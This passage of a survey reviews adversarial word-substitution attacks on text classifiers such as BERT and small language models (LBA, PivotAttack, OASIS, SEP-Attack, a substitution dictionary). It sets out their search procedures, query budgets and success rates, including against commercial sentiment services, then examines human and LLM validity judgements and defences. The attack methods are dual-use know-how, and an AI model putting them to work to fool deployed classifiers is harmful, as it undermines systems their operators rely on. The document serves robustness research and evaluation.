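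Four attacks from 2021 to 2023 refined the later stages. The earliest, called HLA or HLBB in different papers, used a genetic algorithm and needed many queries to maintain its population. TextHoaxer (2022) treated the edits as shifts in word-vector space and used the predicted labels to estimate a gradient at each position. LeapAttack (2022) alternated between real words and continuous vectors to make better use of such estimates. HQA-Attack (2023) reduced the number of queries by predicting the direction in which each substitute should move and testing one intermediate synonym instead of the whole synonym set. Guo and colleagues criticise all four for choosing substitutes one position at a time without revisiting earlier choices, which can prevent the attacks from finding a better combination.

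### LBA and small query budgets

LBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the random start but replaces the step-by-step refinement with sampling. At each step, it picks one of the positions changed in the starting text and proposes a random synonym there. Before spending a query, it calculates how promising the proposal is:

α = min{ 1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)] }

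Here x* is the current text, x′ is the proposal, and g depends on how similar each text is to the original. The function π multiplies two quantities. The first is the quality of the text, a weighted sum of the reduction in changed words (0.50), sentence similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). The second measures how often changes at the chosen position have appeared in successful texts. If three positions have success counts of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

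LBA submits the proposal only if α exceeds a random number, so it occasionally submits a less promising one. If the victim misclassifies the text, the attack also tries restoring more original words. It can revisit any position in the starting set but can't use one outside it, so an unlucky start still limits the attack. The published perplexity term grows as a text becomes less fluent, which would favor bad wording and is presumably a misprint.

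Guo and colleagues tested BERT on 500 texts per dataset, with three query budgets based on how many queries TextFooler usually needs. The table shows the smallest and largest budgets. The label-only attacks all used the same random start, and the paper appears to report one shared success rate for them.

| Dataset | Queries allowed | Label-only: success | Words changed, TextHoaxer | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LBA | TextFooler: success | Words changed, TextFooler |
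|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 15.8% | 14.4% | 12.1% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% | 33.7% | 14.3% | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 17.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 55.9% | 14.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% | 23.7% | 8.2% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 6.6% | 80.1% | 8.3% |
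| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 4.2% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

LBA improves on older attacks by making smaller edits, not by succeeding more often. With 400 queries, it would change about 9 words in an average IMDB review, compared with 38 for HQA-Attack. At the smallest query budgets, it changed 48% fewer words on average than TextHoaxer, the next best on this measure. The paper's text gives the reduction as 56%, which these results do not support. With more queries, LBA's advantage over the older attacks shrank on short texts. On MR with 150 queries, LBA had a similarity score of 0.874 and HQA-Attack had 0.873.

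Surprisingly, the label-only attacks succeeded more often than TextFooler, even though they had less information. One reason is that TextFooler needs about 152 of its 200 queries to rank the words of an average Yelp review, whereas a random start can flip the prediction much sooner. Another is that TextFooler rejects candidates that lower similarity too much, while the label-only attacks seem to have no minimum similarity. Berger and colleagues had already shown that nearly random choices can flip most predictions under loose rules. The result therefore suggests that attackers with a small query budget should not spend it ranking the words of long texts, but it doesn't show that class probabilities are useless.

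An ablation on MR suggests that learning from earlier successes helps LBA. When the attack scored proposals by quality alone, 21.8% of the texts it accepted were misclassified. Adding the position history raised this to 28.8% and lowered the share of changed words from 16.6% to 14.0%.

Guo and colleagues also attacked larger language models used as classifiers. With 50 queries on MR, the label-only attacks flipped 89.6% of LLaMA 2's predictions and 71.7% of a small GPT-4o model's. LBA had to change 19.8% of the words to fool the GPT-4o model, compared with 14.0% for BERT.

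### PivotAttack searches for words that hold a prediction in place

PivotAttack, from March 2026, starts from the original text and uses labels to find a group of words worth changing. A single deletion may never flip the label, but random changes to many words sometimes will. The attacker can keep a group of words S fixed, change the others repeatedly, and count how often the prediction survives. *PivotAttack* calls this the retention precision:

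p_S = P( f(z) = f(x) ), where z is a randomly altered text that keeps all the words in S.

A set of words is a "pivot set" if keeping them nearly always preserves the prediction when other words change. In the sentence "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" protected the prediction more than keeping any other single word, but reaching the threshold of 0.85 required keeping both "great" and "character". In "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the attack found "hard" and "resist", which express praise only in combination. Scoring each word separately could miss such a pair.

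The complete attack works like this:

1. Mask random words several times. If the prediction hardly ever changes, give up on the text and save the queries.
2. Start with an empty set and add the word that gives the highest estimated retention precision.
3. Continue adding words until the set reaches the threshold or the search has used 80% of the budget.
4. Replace the words in the set with near neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, and prefer the replacement that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.
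5. If queries remain, move on to other words in order of their estimated retention precision.

Step 2 is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the goal is to find the best of several slot machines with few pulls. Each possible set is a machine, and each query is a pull. The attack uses more queries on sets whose estimates are still too uncertain to show which set is best.

The statistical guarantee is very weak with the published settings. It states that the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The experiments used ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so the set is only guaranteed to be within 90 percentage points of the best with a probability of at least 15%. The method may still work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't explain why.

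Changing a word also may not overturn a prediction, even if keeping that word is enough to preserve it. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", either word may be enough to keep the label positive, so changing only one would leave the other to support it. Long reviews often contain this kind of repetition, which may be one reason the attack did poorly on Yelp.

The table shows results for BERT with 100 queries per text. The comparison column gives the result of the strongest of seven other label-only attacks on each dataset. The Yahoo dataset contains questions in ten topic classes.

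| Dataset | PivotAttack: success | Words changed | Strongest other attack | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 1.0% | HyGloadAttack | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 2.2% | HyGloadAttack | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 6.4% | LimeAttack | 27.2% | 6.1% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 1.9% | VIWHard | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| MR | 47.5% | 5.9% | HyGloadAttack | 41.3% | 5.7% |

PivotAttack clearly led on the two sets of film-review sentences, tied on Yelp while changing half as many words, and was slightly behind on Amazon. It led HyGloadAttack by less than 1.5 percentage points on all three test sets of entailment pairs.

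In an ablation on a recurrent network, replacing the pivot set with a random group of words lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR. Searching for the right combination therefore helped, but most successes did not depend on it.

*PivotAttack* also tests its attack on two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with one billion. Without task-specific training, Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the Yahoo questions correctly. The attack flipped 93.5% of those correct predictions, probably because they were already fragile. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy rose to 64.0% and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2%. On Yelp, the attack flipped only 3.9% of the fine-tuned model's predictions, compared with 9.7% of BERT's. It flipped more of Gemma 3's Yelp predictions, 39.8%, but that model had no task-specific training.

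### One attack with three success rates

With 100 queries on MR, LBA's success rate against BERT was 93.6% and PivotAttack's was 47.5%, but the two experiments allowed different amounts of editing, so these rates aren't directly comparable. LeapAttack was tested in both experiments and in the SEP-Attack experiments, so it can serve as a common reference. All three rows below are for BERT on MR with 100 queries.

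| Experiment | Limit on words changed | LeapAttack's success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | none stated | 93.6% | 17.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 15%, apparently for every attack | 63.1% | not reported |
| *PivotAttack* | based on 10% | 37.6% | 5.0% |

A strict 10% limit allows only one change in a typical 18-word MR text, since two words would be about 11%. The victim models also differed, with BERT's accuracy before the attack at 96.7% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 85.0% in PivotAttack's. The edit limit is still the most likely reason for most of the gap, because a procedure that starts with many random changes needs queries to bring the text back under a strict limit.

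### OASIS runs several attackers in sequence

Different attacks search in different ways, so one may succeed on a text where another fails. OASIS, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, selects three label-only attacks and runs them in a fixed order. Each attack starts from the original text with whatever queries remain. The sequence ends when one finds a misclassified text that meets the limits on changed words and similarity.

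Chen and colleagues chose the sequence of attacks by testing on their own BERT classifier with 100 correctly classified MR sentences. A genetic algorithm searched for sequences with high success and few changed words, and a second procedure chose one that balanced these aims. The chosen sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The attacker therefore needs a local classifier and a small labelled dataset, plus anything the individual attacks require, such as the separate model that VIWHard trains to recognise important words.

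Seven attacks allow only 7 · 6 · 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three different attacks. The genetic algorithm starts with 30 sequences and runs for ten generations, so it evaluates up to 330 if each generation produces 30 more. In that case, testing all 210 would take less work unless the software stores and reuses results for repeated sequences, though Chen and colleagues say that testing every sequence would be impractical.

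They report no attacks on BERT with the finished sequence. The closest model they attacked is DistilBERT, using 1,000 queries per text, a 10% limit on changed words and a minimum similarity of 0.9.

| Dataset | HQA-Attack alone | OASIS | Words changed, OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 43.8% | 44.8% | 6.9% |
| AG News | 32.5% | 36.8% | 6.0% |
| Yahoo | 55.6% | 61.2% | 3.9% |
| Yelp | 73.9% | 75.1% | 4.0% |

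The two later attacks raised the success rate by 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The gain was larger against a convolutional network on SST-2, where it rose from 36.5% to 52.3%.

The evidence that this sequence is better than a combination of the strongest attacks is less reliable. On Yahoo questions with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, OASIS reached a 56.5% success rate, compared with 49.5% for a sequence of the three attacks that had done best individually. But that sequence also begins with HQA-Attack, which reached 55.8% alone on the same task. Adding attacks after HQA-Attack should not lower the success rate, because it still runs first with the full budget, so the 49.5% and 55.8% results probably come from different conditions. OASIS's lead over HQA-Attack alone was only 0.7 points.

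### Moving the search to substitute models

An attacker can save more queries by doing most of the search on a local model. MAYA's trained agent did this by learning from attacks on a local copy of the victim. T-PGD, the attack in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), instead uses gradients from the attacker's own fine-tuned BERT. It adds a small disturbance to the local model's token vectors, then uses a masked language model's output layer to turn them back into text. It queries the victim only if the new text is more similar to the original than any text it has already tried. If the attack fails, it continues from the disturbed vectors, not from the decoded words, so small steps can build up until a word changes. The output layer decodes every position at once, so one round can change several separate words.

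T-PGD still adjusts its attack to the victim's answers. SEP-Attack, from 2026, finishes its search before contacting the victim. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used four substitutes: ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are relatives of BERT, and a recurrent and a convolutional network. The search tries to lower their combined confidence,

Σₙ wₙ · [ Mₙ(y | x′) − max Mₙ(t | x′) ], where t ranges over the wrong classes.

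Mₙ is the probability from substitute n, and wₙ is its weight. The attacker doesn't know which substitute most resembles the victim, so the attack repeats the search with four different sets of weights. For each set, it does the following ten times:

1. Rank the words by deleting them and checking the substitutes' scores.
2. Replace words with their most damaging synonyms until 20% of the text has changed.
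3. Restore the least useful changes until no more than 15% remains.

This produces up to 40 texts, of which the attacker submits ten. Going past the limit and then restoring words corrects some ranking mistakes, much as the label-only procedure does, but here restoring words requires no queries to the victim model.

To choose the ten, Liu and colleagues replace a few substitutes with close synonyms and check whether the combined confidence stays low. If it does, the text should be more likely to fool an unfamiliar model. On AG News, removing this selection step lowered success only from 58.8% to 58.4%. One reason may be that, under the published setting, the method tests only one variant of a 43-word news item. The Yelp ablation is not a safe basis for a larger claim, because the full method's success rate is 99.1% there but 93.0% in the main experiment.

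The next table shows success rates against BERT. HAWR, an older transfer attack, applies replacement rules learned from a group of models. BBA is a score-based attack that uses a statistical model to choose its queries.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | HAWR, 10 queries | HQA-Attack, 100 queries | BBA, 100 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 38.0% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 47.1% |
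| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 33.0% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 34.4% | 44.0% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 45.4% | 7.1% |

The gap is widest on long reviews, where TextFooler can't finish ranking words within 100 queries. SEP-Attack needs few queries, but it requires four trained classifiers that return class scores, and therefore labelled data for the same task. The tests used the same datasets for these substitute classifiers and the victim. The attack also has no way to check whether it has changed enough words to fool the victim, so it probably uses most of its 15% limit on changed words. That would be about 32 words in an average IMDB review, whereas LBA changed 8 or 9 after hundreds of queries.

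Tests on commercial sentiment services better reflect the case where the attacker doesn't know how the victim was trained. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud, compared with 37.1% for HQA-Attack. Against Alibaba Cloud, SEP-Attack succeeded 64.1% of the time and LeapAttack 59.8%, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few reviews. Transfer can therefore work against an unfamiliar classifier, but its advantage varies by service.

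### A dictionary of harmful substitutions

In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) prepare individual word substitutions instead of complete texts. Their attack on sentiment classifiers flipped 99.70% of BERT's predictions on IMDB with an average of 27.49 queries, changing 5.35% of the words. These figures leave out most of the work of preparing the substitutions.

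To build the dictionary, they selected the 200 most frequent words in the IMDB data, excluding function words and names. They then attacked reviews containing each word with a modified TextFooler and recorded which substitutions appeared in successful attacks. Each substitution w → w′ receives the score

C + L + F − S.

C is the drop in the correct class's probability. L comes from a simple local model of how words affect the classifier, and F is how often the substitution has worked. S is a penalty for changing the meaning. The attack later raises or lowers the score depending on how well the substitution performs.

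Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries, because a substitution that works in one direction seldom works in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the opposite replacement may have little effect on a negative one.

For each new review, the attack queries the victim model for its predicted label and selects the matching dictionary. It applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the prediction changes or it has tried 30, then restores any words it did not need to change. These steps seem to require only labels, but building the dictionary requires class probabilities.

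| Source of the dictionary | Earlier attacks used to adjust it | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | none | 98.51% | 29.11 | 5.43% |
| The victim itself | 2,000 | 99.70% | 27.49 | 5.35% |
| A similar model | none | 97.73% | 31.22 | 5.03% |
| A similar model | 2,000 | 99.29% | 30.01 | 4.98% |

The headline result, in the second row, came after building the dictionary on the victim and running 2,000 attacks on test-set reviews. The third row better shows what an attacker could do with a similar model and no practice on the victim, and the result is still strong. A dictionary built on BERT also transferred to other kinds of network, with success rates above 96% and 34 to 35 queries.

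Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full IMDB dictionary contains about 250,000 scored word pairs and takes less than an hour to build on one graphics processor. They regard the work this adds to each attack as negligible, which is reasonable if the attacker scores the pairs on their own model, but not if every score requires a query to the victim model. In the paper's tests, the finished attack used 79 fewer queries per review than TextFooler. If each pair took only one query to score, the attacker would still have to attack about 3,200 reviews before the dictionary saved queries overall.

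The comparison with TextFooler is uncertain. TextFooler needed 107 queries per review here, but 1,134 in the IMDB tests in its own paper. Ranking the words in an average 215-word IMDB review would take more than 107 queries, so the texts were probably shorter or the experiments counted queries differently. Enhos and colleagues also fine-tuned their victim model on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

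The closest competitor was E2A, an older attack that learns which words matter from separate data but does not score their replacements. It reached 99.36% with 39 queries and changed only 4.07% of the words. Scoring the replacements in advance therefore saved about 12 queries per review but led to slightly more edits. Enhos and colleagues tested the method only on English film reviews with two classes. Attacking a topic classifier would require a separate dictionary, with scores for each change from one class to another.

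## Do the altered texts keep their meaning and their correct label?

Attack software counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier's prediction changes. If the edits have also changed the correct label, the new prediction is right and the attack has not fooled the classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the altered review negative.

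Keeping the meaning and keeping the label are separate conditions. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. In practice, edits more often change the meaning but keep the label. PLAT changed "Excellent food" to "I had nothing but fun", which lost the original meaning but kept the positive sentiment. Keeping the meaning is therefore the stricter condition for most tasks.

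### Why a similarity check can pass an antonym

Attacks check similarity between words, between sentences, or both. The word-level check compares the vectors u and v of the old and new words and requires

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ τ.

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ, so setting a minimum cosine also sets a maximum distance. A minimum of τ = 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and τ = 0.9 allows about 0.45. The sentence-level check applies the same formula to the vectors an encoder produces for two whole texts, or for a 15-word window around the edit.

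*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unacceptable edit, in which changing "expensive" to "cheap" reverses a tweet's complaint that clothes are "so expensive in little sizes". A word-level check should catch this if it uses counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart. A sentence encoder may miss it, because the two texts differ in only one word and most encoders have not been trained to tell such texts apart.

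In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested both checks on news items that TextFooler had attacked. They measured how well the word-level score separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.980 for antonyms but only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.433, which is below chance, so raising the threshold tends to keep these over real synonyms.

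Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder by replacing between one and ten words per item. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even replacements with random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often use a threshold of 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. CLARE relies on a sentence encoder alone to preserve meaning, which helps explain how it could change "plummeted" to "soared".

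Replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus can still change a text's meaning. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of the word the text uses, so it may replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its replacements in successful attacks on BERT. Only 20% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75% were synonyms for a different sense. They identified the senses with WordNet and an automatic tool rather than human readers. A wrong-sense synonym seldom changes the topic of a news item, so these results are stronger evidence of lost meaning than of wrong labels.

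### Tightening the constraints until judges agree

Morris and colleagues, who built TextAttack, asked crowd workers to judge TextFooler's attacks on BERT and an older genetic attack on a recurrent network. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts that had fooled the model. They saw the original and altered versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum of 4 ("agree") for preserving meaning.

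TextFooler's edits were also fairly easy to notice. For half of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. When other workers guessed whether film-review sentences were real or computer-altered, they identified 57% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgement. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on ratings of word pairs. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. The researchers combined these two thresholds with TextFooler's search and a grammar checker to make an attack called TFAdjusted. The table shows its results on BERT.

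| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Tighter rules cut attack success by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word-level threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while success reached 22.9% without the sentence threshold and 5.8% without the grammar checker. A better search did not make up for the tighter rules. On MR, a genetic search raised TFAdjusted's success only from 10.6% to 12.0% and used more than 160 times as many queries.

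More than 5% to 15% of texts may have a valid adversarial version, because a threshold of 0.9 also rejects many acceptable replacements. Berger and colleagues found that words have, on average, fewer than one neighbour that close. Many of the remaining edits change a word's grammatical form. In one case, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" flipped BERT's prediction.

The grammar checker misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per news item to the wrong form, but the same checker reported only 0.97 errors per item. TFAdjusted's texts may therefore be less grammatical than their perfect score on this check suggests, although a wrong verb ending rarely changes the label.

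### Judging one replacement at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people about individual replacements instead of whole texts. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG News items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 replacements, each shown in an 11-word excerpt, by rating from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues counted a replacement as valid if its average score was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

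| Attack | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp | Average score | Valid replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold but the worst human ratings, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that a bad replacement barely changes a sentence encoder's similarity score. BERT-Attack may have done worse here than in its original form, because Hauser and colleagues' list of its constraints doesn't include the antonym filter that Li and colleagues used on sentiment tasks.

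An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is. If p is the share of valid replacements and qᵢ is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ qᵢ · pⁱ.

A TextFooler attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. The average over the actual numbers of replacements is about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks, slightly lower for PWWS's, less than 2% for BERT-Attack's and around 1% for BAE's. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these averages.

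The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But the estimate could also be too low. If each text's replacements were either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The estimate also covers only meaning. A football report can contain several poor synonyms and still obviously be a sports story, so the estimate doesn't show that 96% of the texts have a new correct label.

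However, the replacements do seem to shift the evidence for the label. Of the words that TextFooler replaced on AG News, 67% were relatively more frequent in the correct class than in any other. Only 25% of the new words were, which is the rate expected by chance with four classes. The new words were also rare, with a median of 18 occurrences in the training data compared with 736 for the originals. BERT's predictions may therefore change partly because evidence is lost and partly because the new words are rare.

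### A check against the wrong text

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much TextFooler's success rate rises because it compares each new version with the previous one, which lets the text drift away from the original. The table shows the success rate with this check and with a corrected one, starting from a minimum word similarity of 0.5. Both critical studies give that value for TextFooler, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7.

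| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

TextFooler's own similarity check hardly limited the attack. Comparing each new version with the original text, rather than with the already edited text, lowered the success rate on AG News by 60 percentage points at the same threshold. The choice of comparison text matters most for attacks that make many scattered substitutions. An attack that changes only one word has no earlier edits, so it is compared with the original either way.

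Requiring a word similarity of at least 0.5 lowered BERT-Attack's success rate from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp. Most of its successes on AG News therefore depended on at least one replacement word that fails even this lenient test.

### What the attackers asked their readers

The papers that introduced these attacks reported more favourable human evaluations. Jin and colleagues state that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the class that people assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced the genetic attack, which Morris and colleagues' judges rated at 2.70. The paper reports that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

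The wording of the question explains part of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Hauser and colleagues add that workers who compare two long documents may not examine the few words that changed. Asking readers for a label is also an easier test than asking whether the meaning is the same, and it is more relevant to a claim about fooling a classifier.

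Even label judgements vary with the method. In the CLARE paper, readers gave CLARE's altered news items the original label 68% of the time, almost as often as they did for the unaltered items. Xu and colleagues' readers gave them the original label more than 80% of the time.

Lei and colleagues found a much lower figure for CLARE on Yelp when they compared it with PLAT and MAYA. They randomly selected 100 successful attacks per method and recruited 60 volunteers, six per text, to judge whether the changes preserved the meaning and whether any change reversed the sentiment of the part it modified. The sentiment stayed the same in 77.1% of PLAT's texts, 53.5% of MAYA's and 49.8% of CLARE's. The gap between PLAT and the others is large enough to be convincing, but the gap between MAYA and CLARE is too small to be conclusive with 100 texts per method.

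PLAT is the only one of the three with a filter designed to preserve the label, and this result is the best evidence that such a filter works better than a check on general similarity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because PLAT also generates its phrases differently and the volunteers did not judge a version without the filter.

The filter did not protect the meaning nearly as well. Volunteers thought 39.8% of PLAT's texts and 33.3% of CLARE's kept their original meaning, and MAYA's share was also below 40%. Readers found PLAT's phrases about as fluent as CLARE's edits, preferring PLAT in 33.1% of comparisons and CLARE in 34.6%. They preferred PLAT to MAYA by 45% to 26%.

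The volunteers judged the modified words rather than the whole review, which probably makes label changes look more common than they are. For example, CLARE changed "I love this place" to "I hate this place" in a review that goes on to praise the burgers, the owner and the freshly made food. This counts as a reversal, but a reader might still call the review positive overall.

### Success rates after removing invalid texts

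If S is the attack success rate and L is the share of successful texts that keep their correct label, the share of attacked texts for which the method really fools the victim is

V = S · L.

The table applies this to Lei and colleagues' results for BERT on Yelp.

| Attack | Success rate (S) | Sentiment preserved (L) | Adjusted success (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 98.4% | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 53.5% | 51.9% |
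| CLARE | 97.3% | 49.8% | 48.5% |

When only successful attacks that preserve the sentiment label are counted, PLAT's lead over CLARE grows from 1 percentage point to 27. Both attacks have such high success rates that nearly all of this difference comes from label preservation. Counting successful attacks that preserve meaning instead gives 39.2% for PLAT and 32.4% for CLARE.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the 100 rated texts represent all the method's successes. The volunteers judged each original review alongside a successful attack on it by each of the three methods, so the sample excluded reviews where at least one method failed to flip the prediction. This should matter little on Yelp, where each of the three methods flipped at least 97% of the predictions. It would matter more on AG News, where CLARE succeeded on only 68% of the items in the same paper. Applying the Yelp percentages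 to news topics would also be a mistake, because a change that reverses an opinion may leave the topic unchanged.

The attacks might also be able to do better than this result shows, because each one stops at the first text that changes the prediction, without checking whether a reader would accept it. An attacker who could reject invalid texts and continue the search might find a valid one for some of the same reviews, but this would take more queries.

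Averages over successful attacks, such as the average number of changed words or the average fluency score, have the same problem if they include texts whose correct label has changed. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) avoids this in its naturalness ratings by including only texts to which annotators still gave the original sentiment label.

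### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to help check whether altered texts keep their meaning and correct label. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess texts that label-only attacks produced against BERT with the smallest query budgets. Their validity measure is apparently the share of altered texts that GPT-4o still gives the original label.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on original texts | Validity, HQA-Attack | Validity, TextHoaxer | Validity, LBA |
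|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

On AG News, GPT-4o recognised the topic of LBA's altered texts almost as often as that of the originals. It did much worse on MR, as expected, since changing a single adjective can reverse the sentiment of a short sentence. LBA beat TextHoaxer by only 0.1 points on MR, even though it changed far fewer words. The fluency of LBA's texts was poor on both datasets, at 38.0% on MR and 15.5% on AG News.

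If the validity measure does mean this, LBA's success rate with 50 queries on MR falls from 90.7% to about 60%. But a wrong answer from GPT-4o doesn't prove that the correct label has changed, because the edits may have fooled GPT-4o too. When Guo and colleagues ran label-only attacks directly against a small GPT-4o model, the attacks flipped most of its predictions on MR. Texts written to fool BERT should fool GPT-4o less often than direct attacks would, but they can still cause the measure to underestimate validity.

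Asking a model to compare the original and altered texts may reduce this risk, since the input then shows what changed. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested such a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 150 examples and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's κ was 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with the other, and the two annotators' κ with each other was 0.63. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second person, at least for attacks that try to make language models state falsehoods. The modest agreement between the two annotators also means that a validity rate can depend noticeably on who or what judges the texts.

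Newer rewriting methods can score well on less strict tests of meaning. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) studies rewrites meant to evade detectors of AI-written text. Three annotators examined 300 rewrites and found at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic, and GPT-4o rated the methods between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Staying on topic is probably good enough for a rewrite meant to evade such a detector, but it is not enough for an attack on a sentiment classifier, because a rewritten restaurant review can still discuss the food while reversing the verdict.

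## Do defences built against single-word changes hold against multi-word ones?

The answer depends on the defence. Training a classifier with slightly shifted word vectors clearly weakened TextFooler, which replaces single words, but not MAYA or PLAT, which rewrite phrases. Adding random noise inside the classifier lowered MAYA's success rate by about as much as TextFooler's. MAYA still flipped at least 70% of BERT's predictions on AG News against each of six defences.

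### Training on altered texts

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on the kind of altered text an attacker would write, with each text keeping its original label. Ivgi and Berant compared two ways of doing this. In offline training, the developer trains a classifier, attacks it on every training text, and trains a new classifier on the original and altered texts. In online training, the developer attacks the classifier at every training step and fills half of each batch with the altered texts, which are therefore updated as the classifier changes.

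Online training made classifiers considerably more robust than offline training did, but it took much longer. Adding four to eight versions of each text with random synonyms worked at least as well as offline training and was about ten times as fast.

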